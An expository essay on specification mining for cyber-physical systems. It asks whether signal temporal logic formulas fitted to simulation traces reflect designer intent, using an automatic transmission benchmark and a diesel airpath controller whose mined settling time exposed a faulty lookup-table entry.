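# Whether temporal logic requirements mined from traces capture designer intent

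## What a mined requirement is, and what it would mean to match intent

Requirement mining, also called specification mining, computes a statement about a system's behavior from recordings of that behavior. An engineer runs or simulates the system, such as a car's transmission controller, a robot or a piece of software, and records what happens over time. A program then searches for a logical formula that fits the recordings. The result looks like a requirement written by hand, such as "engine speed always stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute". But an engineer who writes that sentence is stating what the engine ought to do, while a mining tool produces it because the engine did stay below 4,500 on the recorded runs. If the controller had a fault on those runs, the formula also reflects that fault.

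Designer intent is what the people responsible for a system want it to do and never do, whether or not they have written it down. One cannot tell from a mined formula alone whether it matches that intent.

### Why engineers mine

Engineers usually start with a specification. They simulate a design, compare the results with the specification, and change the design when the two disagree. *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) calls mining the inverse problem, in which one starts with some recordings and looks for a specification that they satisfy.

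Engineers mine requirements from traces because the specification is often missing. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, a collaboration between Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) describe industrial requirements as "often vague, non-modular, evolving, or sometimes simply unknown". The requirements they had encountered in the car industry included "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". No tool can check a simulation against "better fuel-efficiency". The problem is worse for old controller code, which engineers have usually refined for years without formal documents and which few people besides the original developers understand. A mined formula gives the people who inherit such code an exact description of some of its behaviour, such as the highest speed the model reaches or the shortest time it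 stays in one gear. They can also compare versions by using a formula mined from a research prototype to test the production code.

Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, list further uses, including completing outdated specifications, finding bugs, generating tests and explaining black-box components. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, in *Mining parametric temporal logic properties in model-based design for cyber-physical systems*, describe the aim more loosely as exploring which properties a system satisfies. Language models can now do some of the work of writing specifications by translating English requirements into formulas. But *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) points out that this requires clear documentation. So mining is most attractive where nobody wrote down the intent, but that is also where it is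 hardest to compare a mined formula with the intent.

### Traces and signal temporal logic

A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as speed or temperature, expressed as a function from time to the real numbers. A trace is a recording of one or more signals from a single run or simulation. Sensors and simulators give values only at separate instants, so Asarin and colleagues join neighboring samples with straight lines and treat the result as continuous.

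Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about such signals. It dates from 2004 and grew out of work on circuits that mix analog and digital parts. Its ancestor, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a run as a sequence of steps at which propositions are true or false. STL adds numerical comparisons, such as speed ≤ 120, and time windows measured on a clock. It has three main operators, which apply to these comparisons.

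"Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of a window. "Always, from 0 to 10 seconds, speed ≤ 120" fails if the speed reaches 121 even for an instant. "Eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment. "Eventually, within 5 seconds, temperature > 80" holds if the temperature passes 80 once in that time, even if it then falls back. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. "Brake torque > 10 until speed < 1, between 2 and 4 seconds from now" holds if the speed drops below 1 at some moment in that window and the torque stays above 10 up to that moment.

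Engineers nest these operators to describe realistic behavior. Maler and Ničković, who invented the language, give the example of a signal x that has to settle after a disturbance. The absolute value of x must always be less than 6, and whenever a trigger fires, that value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a trace satisfies a formula doesn't show how close the trace was to the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One only "barely" satisfies it, and a little added noise makes it fail. Robustness measures this difference as a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates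 it. The number's size indicates how large a disturbance the trace could absorb before the verdict changed.

The calculation is simple. At each moment, the robustness of speed ≤ 120 is 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest such value in its window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. A run that peaks at 110 therefore has a robustness of +10 for "always speed ≤ 120", and any other run that stays within less than 10 of it at every moment must satisfy the formula as well. A run that peaks at 125 scores −5. (The number is less meaningful once a formula mixes units. If one part has a margin of 10 miles per hour and the other a margin of 300 revolutions per minute, the rule simply picks the 10, and Jin and colleagues use a tool that can weight the parts to correct for this.)

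### Templates and tight parameters

With most mining tools, the user supplies a template, an STL formula with some of its numbers left blank, and the tool fills in the blanks. Asarin and colleagues, who introduced this parametric form of STL, distinguish magnitude parameters, which stand for thresholds on a signal, from timing parameters, which stand for bounds in a time window. Their test case uses both kinds: whenever x reaches or exceeds a threshold p, it must fall below p within s₂ time units and then stay below p for s₁. They note that this pattern matters for systems as different as heart pacemakers and nuclear plant cooling.

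The settings of the blanks that make the formula true on a trace form what Asarin and colleagues call the validity domain. With several traces, the tool keeps the settings that work for all of them, which is the intersection of their validity domains. Most parameters have a fixed polarity, which makes the search easier. Raising such a parameter either always makes the formula easier to satisfy or always makes it harder. If "always x ≤ 100" holds on a trace, so does "always x ≤ 101", so the tool can approximate the edge of the domain by binary search.

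In an invented example, a signal x peaks at 90, 95 and 97 in three runs of a machine, and the template is "always x ≤ p". Each run allows any p at or above its own peak, so together they allow any p from 97 upward, including 100 and 5,000. The tool returns 97, the largest observed peak, and the other two runs don't affect the result. This bound is tight because a lower one, such as 96.9, would make the formula fail on the third run. (If the template were "always x < p", 97 would also fail, and the tool would return a value slightly above it.)

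Jin and colleagues define tightness with a tolerance δ. A setting is δ-tight for a trace if the formula holds there but fails at another setting within δ of it. They want tightness because it is of little use to learn that a car never exceeds 200 miles per hour, and more useful to learn that it can reach 100 but not 101. Asarin and colleagues justify tightness by the data available. The tool receives only traces that occurred, with no examples of impossible ones, so only a preference for strict formulas keeps it from returning the useless 5,000.

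More than one formula can satisfy that preference. Suppose a car keeps speeding up, reaching 60 miles per hour after 10 seconds and 100 after 25, and the template is "for the first τ seconds, speed ≤ π". Then "at most 60 for the first 10 seconds" and "at most 100 for the first 25 seconds" are both tight, as are the corresponding formulas for all the times in between. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues tightens the parameters one at a time in an order the user can choose, and a different order gives a different formula from the same recording.

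A tight formula is also easily broken, as Asarin and colleagues acknowledge. At p = 97 the third run has a robustness of exactly zero, so even a slightly larger wobble would violate the formula. They write that one could argue it is safer to pick values deep inside the validity domain, and they suggest offering the user a range of compromises between tightness and robustness. Bartocci and colleagues instead recommend points on the boundary, because a looser formula may allow too much. Both positions seem reasonable, and the traces are not enough to choose between them, because how much margin a limit should have depends on what happens to the machine, or to the people near it, at 98.

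### What the formula certifies and what intent would need

"Always x ≤ 97" is guaranteed to hold on the three recorded runs, and 97 is the smallest p for which the template "always x ≤ p" holds on all of them. The guarantee does not extend to a fourth run or to any property that the template cannot express.

Matching intent requires much more. The formula would have to hold on every behavior the designers want and fail on every behavior they do not want, including behaviors nobody has recorded. If the designers accept anything up to 120, the mined formula is too strict and will flag a harmless run that peaks at 110. If they wanted x to stay at or below 92, and a fault in the controller lets it drift higher, the formula is too lenient. It holds on the runs at 95 and 97, even though both exceed the intended limit.

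The three traces and the mined formula are the same in both stories. A better search algorithm would not help, because its only inputs, the traces and the template, are identical in the two cases. The bound could be right. Perhaps the controller cuts the power at 97 by design and the test runs pushed it that far. But only someone who knows about the cutoff could recognize 97 as the intended bound.

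The template can also be wrong. The designers may accept a peak of 97 that lasts a second but object strongly if x stays at 91 for a minute. No value of p expresses that, and a tool that only fills in p will still return 97.

### Description and norm

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, borrows two terms from grammar. An indicative statement describes what is the case, and an optative statement expresses a wish. His running example is a lift. When the motor is switched on with its polarity set upward, the car will start to rise within 0.2 seconds. This statement is indicative because it describes a fact about the equipment, which the software developer has to take as given. When a passenger presses the open-doors button at a floor, the doors should begin to open within 0.5 seconds. This one is optative because it describes something the customer wants and the developer has to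 bring about.

In STL both sentences fit one template: always, if the trigger occurs, then eventually within τ seconds the response occurs. STL has no grammatical mood, so "will" and "should" come out as the same formula. Jackson was mainly concerned with a machine's surroundings, but he extends the point to agents, which for him include programs. In his account, a careful engineer lists the properties an existing program has separately from the properties people require of it. A mined formula belongs on the first list, and moving it to the second is a separate step that a person has to take.

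The descriptive and normative readings differ when a new run violates the formula, for example when the machine peaks at 99 and the mined bound is 97. On the descriptive reading, the formula was an incomplete summary and the engineer raises the bound to 99, while on the normative reading the formula stands and the run is evidence of a fault. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) draws the same contrast between scientific theories and specifications. People revise a theory when it does not fit the world, but they revise a program when it does not fit its specification. The paper adds that specifications are sometimes wrong or unrealistic, and then people revise the specification instead. Nobody chose the bound of 97, so this exception may well be the common case for mined bounds.

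Some users need only the descriptive reading. Asarin and colleagues had experimental biology in mind as one application, where a scientist wants a short, readable summary of measured data and there is no designer's intent to match.

Engineers also separate verification from validation. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. The software engineer Barry Boehm's version, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats, is a pair of questions: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. (Usage is loose. Jin and colleagues write "validation"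 for comparing simulations with requirements, which on NASA's definitions is closer to verification.)

Verification means checking that a system satisfies a given formula, and validation means checking that the formula, or the system, is what the stakeholders wanted. A mined formula always holds on the traces it was mined from, so verifying it on them is uninformative. Verifying a later version of the controller against the formula is more useful, because a failure shows that the behavior has changed, but a fault in both versions will pass. Jackson warned of the same gap in handwritten specifications, where software may satisfy its specification and still have disastrous results because the specification did not capture what people needed.

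### Labels, and running the system again

One way to include intent is to have people judge the traces before mining. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey methods that do this for LTL. The user labels traces of desirable behavior as positive examples and traces of undesirable behavior as negative examples. The tool then looks for the smallest formula that holds on every positive example and on none of the negative ones. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) describes the problem in nearly the same way, as finding a formula that separates the two sets. Requiring a small formula is meant to prevent overfitting, since a tool could otherwise list the differences between the examples and learn nothing that carries over to new runs. If there are no negative examples, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which holds on every trace.

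The word "positive" has two meanings in the literature. Asarin and colleagues use "positive examples" for traces that occurred, and they have no negative examples, which would be traces that cannot occur. Neider and Roy mean traces that are desirable. The two senses are easy to confuse, and doing so turns a description into a norm that nobody chose. A recorded run becomes a positive example in the second sense only when somebody who knows what the system is for has looked at it, or at least vouched for it.

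Labels would narrow the possible values of p for the three invented runs. In the story with the faulty controller, if an engineer marks the run that peaks at 90 as acceptable and the runs that peak at 95 and 97 as unacceptable, p must be at least 90 and less than 95. That range includes the intended 92, but the tight choice is still 90. Even correct labels therefore only bound the intended value, and narrowing the range would take more labeled runs with peaks between 90 and 95.

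Negative examples can be hard to obtain. Neider and Roy point out that producing them may be infeasible or put people at risk in areas such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices. Labels can also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) discusses methods that tolerate mistakes such as a positive trace labeled negative. These methods typically minimize the share of examples that the formula gets wrong instead of requiring a perfect fit.

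The other way to add information is to collect more traces. Bartocci and colleagues call mining passive when the tool works from a fixed set of traces, and active when it can run the system, or a model of it, to generate new ones and steer the search. They reviewed 15 procedures from 21 papers and found only one approach that used a model of the system. Jin and colleagues developed that approach, in which a tool called a falsifier looks for runs that break the current formula.

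Active mining addresses one weakness of the bound at 97. If the machine can reach 99, a good search may find a run that does, and the bound will rise. The formula then describes the system better, but it may not be any closer to what the designers wanted. In the faulty controller example it moves further away, because every new extreme run pushes p further above 92.

In an older kind of active learning, the learner questions a teacher instead of the system. In their survey, Bartocci and colleagues trace this approach to an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata, which are simple state machines. The learner may ask whether a particular sequence belongs to the target language, or whether its current guess is correct. For a mined requirement, a designer could be the teacher and answer according to what they intended. Bartocci and colleagues caution that a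 teacher is not always available, and with legacy code the people who could have answered may have left the company years ago.

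## An automatic transmission model: the limits wanted and the limits mined

Jin and colleagues illustrate their mining method using a computer model of a car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. They published the example in 2013 and repeated it with more experiments in their 2015 paper. The model is based on a demonstration by MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a real industrial model, but it has the necessary mechanical parts. The inputs are the driver's throttle and brake. A block of logic picks the gear by comparing the car's speed with a threshold that depends on the current gear and the throttle. In an example from MathWorks' *Model an Automatic Transmission Controller*, a car in second gear at 25% throttle shifts up once it passes 30 miles per hour.

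Suppose a designer wants the car never to exceed 120 miles per hour (mph) and the engine never to exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). A single 30-second simulation breaks both limits. An engineer learns little from this, because it doesn't show how far the model can overshoot or which limits it does stay within. So Jin and colleagues replace the two numbers with blanks and mine values to fill them.

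### How the loop works

The template is "always speed < π₁, and always engine speed < π₂". The program first simulates the model on an ordinary input and fits the tightest parameters to that one trace. The resulting candidate is probably much too strict, since an ordinary drive won't reach the car's top speed.

Next, a falsifier searches for an input that makes the model violate the candidate. If it finds one, the program adds the new trace to its collection, refits the parameters to all the traces, and runs the falsifier on the new candidate. When a search finds no violation, the program returns the current candidate as the mined requirement.

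Slides by Jin and colleagues illustrate the loop with a signal x whose upper bound starts at 3.6, rises to 3.8 after a first round of counterexamples and ends at 4.1. The bound can only rise, because each round adds traces that the formula has to accommodate and never removes any. When the formula has only one blank to fill, each new candidate is therefore more permissive than the last.

The falsifier's task is hard because the throttle can follow infinitely many curves over 30 seconds. Jin and colleagues reduce each curve to a few numbers, such as the size of a step in the throttle and the moment it happens. The falsifier picks random starting points among the possible settings of these numbers, simulates the model at each, and calculates the robustness of the candidate on the resulting trace. From each starting point, it then adjusts the input in small moves that lower the robustness. The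 user decides how many starting points to try, and that choice matters a great deal.

### 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm

For the speed template, the loop returned limits of 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm. Jin and colleagues ran it with four different settings, and all four gave the same pair of limits. The simplest setting described the input with one number and took 120 simulations, while the most elaborate used four numbers and ten starting points and took 2,362. The car reaches both maxima under constant full throttle, so Jin and colleagues knew the correct limits independently of the tool, and its results matched them.

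The mined formula is true of the model, and it shows that the model exceeds the wanted limits by 35.5 mph and 357 rpm. The two formulas are logically compatible, since any run that stays below 120 mph also stays below 155.5 mph. But they conflict when used as requirements, because a run that peaks at 150 mph and 4,700 rpm satisfies the mined formula and breaks both wanted limits. An engineer who used the mined formula as the specification would have approved behavior that the wanted limits were meant to forbid.

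The wish is hypothetical, so it may not be the designers' intent, and the mined formula may not record a fault. MathWorks states no limit on speed or engine speed, and the controller it describes selects gears but does not control the throttle. Other researchers have written different limits for the same demonstration. Hoxha and colleagues use 120 *kilometers* per hour and join the two limits with "or" instead of "and". Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) proposed the model as a standard test problem in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, and a yearly competition between falsifiers now uses it. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the competition's rules in full. The rules include a speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds and an engine speed below 4,750 rpm for the first 10. These look like numbers that make good test problems.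 The example can show that a mined limit differs from a stated one, but not which of them a car maker would have wanted.

### Time in second gear

Rapid gear changes make the ride jerky, so a designer may want the gearbox to stay in each gear for some minimum time. Another template expresses this for second gear: "whenever the gearbox shifts into second gear, it stays there for at least τ seconds". A larger τ is stricter here, and τ must decrease whenever the falsifier finds a shorter stay.

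The 2013 and 2015 papers report five attempts to mine this number. One used the falsifier S-TaLiRo, from Arizona State University, and another used an extended version of the authors' own tool, Breach. The other three used Breach with different numbers of random starting points.

| Paper | Falsifier | Simulations | Mined minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | S-TaLiRo | 130 | 1.79 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 5 starting points | 77 | 1.05 s |
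| 2015 | Breach, 100 starting points | 243 | 0.1367 s |
| 2013 | Breach | 1,015 | 0.102 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 1,000 starting points | 1,246 | 0.0586 s |

(The text of the 2013 paper gives 0.112 seconds for the Breach result instead of 0.102.)

The longest value in the table is about thirty times the shortest. The program returned the 1.05 seconds in the second row after five rounds, stopping as designed when the falsifier found no further violation. An engineer who saw only that row would have had a believable rule for a smooth ride. With 1,000 starting points, the same program on the same template returned a minimum about one eighteenth as long. The mined requirement therefore largely reflects how hard the tool searched.

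The search was difficult because gears are whole numbers, a reason unrelated to comfort. The robustness of "gear = 2" is −1 when the car is in first gear and 0 when it is in second, and a slightly different throttle usually leaves it unchanged. An optimizer that works by small improvements therefore has no slope to follow. It stays near its starting point, and the outcome depends on how well the random starting points cover the inputs. In 2013 Jin and colleagues got their tighter result by switching off local improvement and sampling at random. They also added an input parameter for the time when the driver first accelerates, and ruled out pressing the throttle and the brake together. They could not express such restrictions in S-TaLiRo, and they say a fair comparison of the two tools would require them.

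Computing time is not a good measure of effort either. The S-TaLiRo attempt ran only 130 simulations in more than five hours, because it spent nearly all of that time calculating robustness, at about two and a half minutes per trace.

A stay of 0.0586 seconds might be acceptable. Jin and colleagues report that the very short stays came from the sequence first, second, third, where the car passes briefly through second on the way up. In MathWorks' description, the shift thresholds depend on the throttle. This could explain the short stays, since a driver who accelerates hard in first gear and then lifts off may already be going fast enough for third. Jin and colleagues use the words "definitely undesirable" only for a short visit that returns to the previous gear, such as first, second, first. They tested a variant of the template for those sequences and concluded that the model does not produce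 them.

That distinction depends on which gears come before and after, so a template that measures only time in second gear can't express it. Hoxha and colleagues describe a question Ford published in 2002 that was also about the order of gears. The company released a simple but realistic powertrain model and asked whether constant driving conditions could ever make it shift from second gear to first and back to second. If so, the earlier shift from first to second was unnecessary. This question is much closer to recorded intent than anything in the demonstration model, but it contains no numerical parameter to mine.

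### What an unsuccessful search proves

If the smallest robustness the falsifier finds is not negative, the pseudocode in the 2015 paper reports that the system satisfies the formula. That would be correct if the minimum were exact, but Jin and colleagues say that no solver can guarantee an exact minimum for models of this kind. The underlying problem is undecidable, meaning no program can settle it for every model and formula. Some tools prove such properties for restricted kinds of model, but in Jin and colleagues' experience those tools do not scale to complex control systems.

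The 2025 competition tested tools on a version of the same transmission model, giving each tool ten trials per rule and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. For the rule that speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds, uniform random search and two of the guided tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, found no violation in any trial. A mining loop built on any of the three could have accepted 120 as a safe bound after about 15,000 simulations, even though the rule is false. FReaK, which builds a simplified copy of the model and calculates the worst run on the copy, found a violation in all ten trials, after 4.8 simulations on average.

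Statistical bounds are of limited help. Part-X, one of the competing methods, estimates with 95% confidence what share of the possible inputs violates a rule. For the rule that the car stays in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, Part-X found no violation and put the upper bound on that share at zero, but FReaK found a violation in every trial. The two results may not cover the same set of drives, because entrants could describe their inputs differently. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyze these bounds in depth.

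Hoxha and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by turning the task around. They mine the parameter values for which a formula certainly *fails*. In one example the rule is that engine speed stays at or below 4,500 rpm for the first θ seconds. After 500 simulations their search returned θ ≈ 2.45, together with a run at nearly full throttle that breaks the limit within that time. The rule therefore fails for 2.45 seconds and for any longer period, and no later search can overturn that. Whether it holds for 2.3 seconds remains open. (A coarse grid of 3,000 simulations had put the edge at about 2.8, so a reader of the grid alone might have thought 2.5 seconds safe.)

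The results of Jin and colleagues also contain a guarantee of this kind, although they present it the other way round. A tight value of 0.0586 seconds means that the program has a trace in which the gearbox left second gear after about that long. This is certain, at least for the model. The requirement, that the gearbox never leaves sooner, is uncertain because it rests only on a search that found no counterexample.

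### Which blank comes first, and which way the bound points

The remaining template states that the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while engine speed stays below π, where τ and π are the blanks to fill. Larger values of either make the requirement stricter, because the car must then stay below 100 mph for longer or with higher engine speeds allowed.

When Jin and colleagues gave priority to time, the loop returned 12.20 seconds and 4,997 rpm. The engine-speed limit adds no constraint, since the mined maximum for the engine is 4,857 rpm and no known run gets near 4,997. The result is therefore a limit on acceleration, namely that the car cannot reach 100 mph in under 12.20 seconds. When they gave priority to engine speed, the loop returned 3,682 rpm and 49.90 seconds. This time limit is so long that it hardly constrains anything, so the result is mainly about the minimum engine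 speed. Even with about 50 seconds available, the car needs at least 3,682 rpm to reach 100 mph.

Hoxha and colleagues study nearly the same template and avoid choosing an order. Their algorithm repeats the search with different weights on the two parameters and maps the whole region of pairs for which the formula fails. An engineer can then see how much a few more seconds would reduce the engine speed. The map is more informative than one arbitrary corner of the region, but someone still has to pick a point to use as a requirement.

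The figure of 3,682 rpm also appears inconsistent with results from 2013, when the same template and priority gave 3,278 rpm with S-TaLiRo and 3,273 with Breach, both at just over 49.9 seconds. The running text of the 2015 paper still gives 3,278, but its table gives 3,682. Because the 2013 values were tight, the experiments behind them had included runs in which the car reached 100 mph in about 50 seconds with the engine below roughly 3,280 rpm. Unless the model or the permitted inputs changed between the papers, such runs almost certainly refute the 2015 formula. The loop that produced that formula had completed 23 rounds and 1,475 simulations without finding such a run. The paper doesn't comment on the difference, which may be a misprint.

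"Cannot reach 100 mph in under 12.20 seconds" is a *lower* bound on acceleration time. Jin and colleagues describe it as a measure of performance, a way to find out how fast the car can go. It works for that purpose, but it is odd as a requirement because most designers would want an upper bound on the time the car takes to reach 100 mph. If a later version of the gearbox managed it in 11 seconds, it would violate the mined formula, but the designers would presumably welcome the improvement. Someone might want a lower bound to protect the tires or an inexperienced driver, for example, but the right limit would match exactly what this engine can do only by coincidence.

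To mine the upper bound, the template needs a condition on the driver as well as a reversed inequality, such as "if the throttle is fully open and the brake is off". Without one, "the car reaches 100 mph within T seconds" fails for every T, because the driver might never touch the throttle. Jin and colleagues give a condition on the input followed by a condition on the output as the general form for control requirements, but none of their transmission templates has an input clause. If one were added, and if full throttle is the quickest way to 100 mph, the tool would return about 12.3 seconds as the upper bound, because the model is deterministic and the car starting from rest would have only one run under that condition. The two templates would then yield practically the same number, one as a minimum time and the other as a maximum. A car that takes 11 seconds would satisfy the upper bound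 and violate the lower one, and the trace provides no basis for choosing between them.

### "Likely to be close to the actual requirement"

Jin and colleagues know that their falsifier can miss violations. They argue that a mined formula is still useful because the falsifier could not disprove it even after extensive simulation, and it is "thus likely to be close to the actual requirement". This argument depends on what "actual requirement" means.

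In context it seems to mean the strictest formula of the given shape that is true of the model. On that reading, the speed and engine limits support the claim, because the loop found the exact values every time. The time in second gear counts against it, because the 1.05-second result had also survived its search and was wrong by a factor of about eighteen. The two cases differ in how smoothly robustness responds to the input. A user can partly test for this by increasing the search effort and watching whether the answer settles. The time in second gear had not settled, since it fell again by more than half between 100 and 1,000 starting points.

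Knowledge of the design can supply information that the traces lack. According to MathWorks, the shift logic runs once every 40 milliseconds, and a shift goes ahead only if its condition has lasted a set number of these ticks. This prevents needless shifts caused by noise. If the version that Jin and colleagues used had the same clock, 0.0586 seconds is less than two ticks, so the minimum can't fall much further. The waiting period is the only thing in the documentation that resembles an intention about how soon the gearbox may shift again, and an engineer can read it from the model without mining.

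If "actual requirement" means what the designers want, the claim holds only if the model already behaves as they want and comes near the edge of what they allow. Had they wanted a top speed of at most 160 mph, the mined bound would have climbed toward 160 from below, and a better search would have brought it closer. With a wanted limit of 120 mph, however, a search that stopped early at 125 mph would have come closer to that limit than the correct answer of 155.5. The mined dwell times also move away from the competition's rule of at least 2.5 seconds in each gear as the search improves. The least effective search came nearest, at 1.79 seconds, and the most thorough ended furthest away, at 0.0586 seconds. Nobody has said that 2.5 seconds was the design goal, though, and random search finds a violation of that rule for second gear after about four simulations on average.

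The authors' slides describe mined values more cautiously than the sentence in the paper does, calling them "as-is" properties of the design and proposing to ask the designer whether the values are OK. The same method later revealed a real fault in an engine controller, which a designer confirmed. For the gearbox, it would be better to show the designer the trace along with the number. A designer who hears "0.0586 seconds in second gear" may well object, then withdraw the objection on seeing that the car was shifting from first to third.

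## A diesel engine controller: a mined settling time that exposed a fault

Jin and colleagues also tried their method on an experimental airpath controller, which regulates the air that a diesel engine takes in. Engineers were still developing this model, and the researchers could question its designers, whereas the gearbox was a demonstration model and nobody had recorded what its designers wanted. The controller model had more than 4,000 Simulink blocks, including lookup tables, switching elements and blocks of arbitrary Matlab code. Its two inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed. The researchers studied the pressure in the intake manifold, the chamber that feeds air to the cylinders. For proprietary reasons, they withheld the mined values and published only the templates, the effort involved and the shapes of the traces.

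### Overshoot and settling time

Within each simulation the engine speed stays constant while the fuel injection rate jumps from one level to another. Control engineers commonly use such a step to see how a system copes with a sudden change. The pressure should then move to a calculated reference value. In the templates, x is the difference between the pressure and that reference. (The text of both papers introduces x as the pressure itself, but the plots show the difference, and the settling-time template makes sense only on that reading.)

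The designers told the researchers that overshoot, how far the pressure rises above its reference, mattered. The overshoot template is "from the jump to the end of the run, x < π". The falsifier found counterexamples to seven candidates but none to the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. The result is the highest peak the search could find, and Jin and colleagues report nothing odd about it.

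They then turned to settling time, with the template "from time τ to the end of the run, the absolute value of x is less than π". A smaller π tends to require a larger τ, because a signal takes longer to settle into a narrow band around its reference than into a wide one. Jin and colleagues did publish numbers for a similar template on another model, a fuel controller for a gasoline engine. Prioritizing a narrow band gave a band of 0.005 and a settling time of 1.405, while prioritizing time reduced the settling time to 1.244 and widened the band to 0.0075. They considered both results valuable, the first as a measure of precision and the second as a measure of speed.

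For the diesel engine, a designer prioritized a shorter settling time over a smaller error, as long as the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude.

### A settling time at the end of the run

The loop stopped after four rounds. The mined τ was very close to the end of the simulation, and the error was still larger than the tolerance.

An invented example shows how a tool arrives at such a value. Suppose a run lasts 50 seconds, the tolerance is 10 units, and x swings smoothly between −20 and 20 every two seconds without dying down. It stays within the tolerance for only a third of a second at a time, as it passes through zero. If τ is 30, or any other value up to about 49.7, the next swing breaks the formula. The tool therefore has to move τ almost to the end of the run. The resulting formula is true, but it constrains so little of the run that nearly any run would satisfy it.

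The trace from the diesel model showed this kind of sustained oscillation, which control engineers call hunting. Jin and colleagues had not expected it. They learned from discussions with the designers that it was a real bug, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table. Engineers store precomputed values in such tables so that the controller can approximate its control law quickly, and a wrong entry can spoil the response without crashing the program.

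### Where the intent came from

The fault was found because people had supplied intent that the traces did not contain. The reference value they supplied defines what the pressure should be, so x already measured deviation from the intended pressure before any mining began. The designers had also chosen manifold pressure as the signal to watch and ranked speed above precision.

The 10% tolerance mattered most, because it made the result look wrong. Without a limit on π, a tool that prioritizes time would not need to set τ at the end. In the invented example, it would return τ = 0 and a π just above 20, which means "the error always stays below about 20 units". Someone who kept the actual output, with its late τ and large error, without knowing the 10% rule would also have a correct formula, and both formulas permit the oscillation.

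In a slide headed "Mine for one version, get many free", Jin and colleagues propose mining requirements from version 0 of a design and checking versions 1 and 2 against them. If they had done this with either of those formulas, every later controller with the same wrong table entry would have passed. A repaired controller would also have passed, assuming its error never exceeded the old peak, so the check could not have distinguished faulty controllers from repaired ones.

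Even with the tolerance, a milder fault could have gone unnoticed. If the wrong entry had only raised the settling time from two seconds to four, the tool would have returned four seconds, and only a person who expected two would have recognized the fault. The diesel fault was easy to notice because it kept the pressure from settling at all.

The designers still had to judge what the odd result meant. A settling time at the end of the run could also mean that the simulation was too short, or that no real engine would receive the test input. In 2013 Jin and colleagues mentioned other suspicious behaviors in the same model. Some were "Zeno-like", meaning that the model appeared to switch back and forth ever faster within a short time. They suspected either an error in the model or badly chosen settings in the numerical solver, which calculates the simulation, but reported no verdict from the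 designers. If the solver caused the behavior, the controller was not at fault.

### Mining as a search for bugs

Jin and colleagues present the case as evidence that mining can serve as a guided form of debugging. To search for a suspected oscillation directly with a falsifier, an engineer has to write a formula for it, usually without knowing its amplitude, frequency or start time. Jin and colleagues suggest mining roughly the opposite property, that the signal settles to a steady value within some time. Each new candidate requirement then directs the falsifier away from behavior it has already found, toward runs that settle later or never.

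The argument is plausible, and the diesel bug is one case that supports it. But Jin and colleagues did not compare mining with a plain search on this model. Once the designer had named the tolerance, an engineer could have used an ordinary falsifier to look for a run that breaks the rule "from halfway through the run onward, the error stays within 10%". A run that never settles breaks that rule too. Mining saved the researchers from choosing a deadline, which helps when nobody knows how fast the pressure should settle. The experiment doesn't show whether mining also found the faulty run sooner than a plain search would have.

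### The repaired version

The designers corrected the fault and removed some blocks to speed up the control code, leaving about 3,000 blocks. Jin and colleagues then mined both templates again, this time setting the final search for a violation at 2,000 simulations.

| Version | Template | Rounds | Simulations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Overshoot | 8 | 7,000 | 13 |
| Original | Settling time | 4 | not given | not given |
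| Repaired | Overshoot | 5 | 4,733 | 4.12 |
| Repaired | Settling time | 18 | 100,828 | 9.15 |

(The last count may be a misprint. It implies about a third of a second per simulation, while the overshoot row implies about three seconds on the same model. With one zero fewer, 10,828, the two rates would nearly agree.)

In the slowest-settling run the search found, the pressure settled and the hunting was gone. This is good evidence that the repair worked, though, as with the gearbox, it is not proof. Jin and colleagues do not report whether the designers considered the new settling time short enough.

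They mined the new version afresh instead of testing it against the old formulas. For settling time they had little choice, because the old result was useless as a test. The old overshoot limit could have been used, but it came from a model with a wrong table entry, which may have affected the peak. If the repair made the pressure respond faster and overshoot a little more, the correct controller would exceed the limit mined from the faulty one.

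### "De facto" specifications

Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues give the best defense of using mined formulas anyway in *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, a position paper from Toyota. They argue that simulations, which are plentiful even where the written requirements are too vague to check, hold a large amount of design knowledge. A tool can extract "de facto" specifications from the simulations, and an engineer then refines these into formal requirements. These requirements replace the old documents and guide the step from prototype to product and any later revisions.

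On this account, a mined formula is a draft, so its mistakes don't count against it. Correcting a draft may also be easier than starting from nothing. A designer who can't say offhand how much overshoot is acceptable may still recognize that a particular number is too high. The diesel case supports this, since the designers understood what the oscillation meant when the researchers showed it to them.

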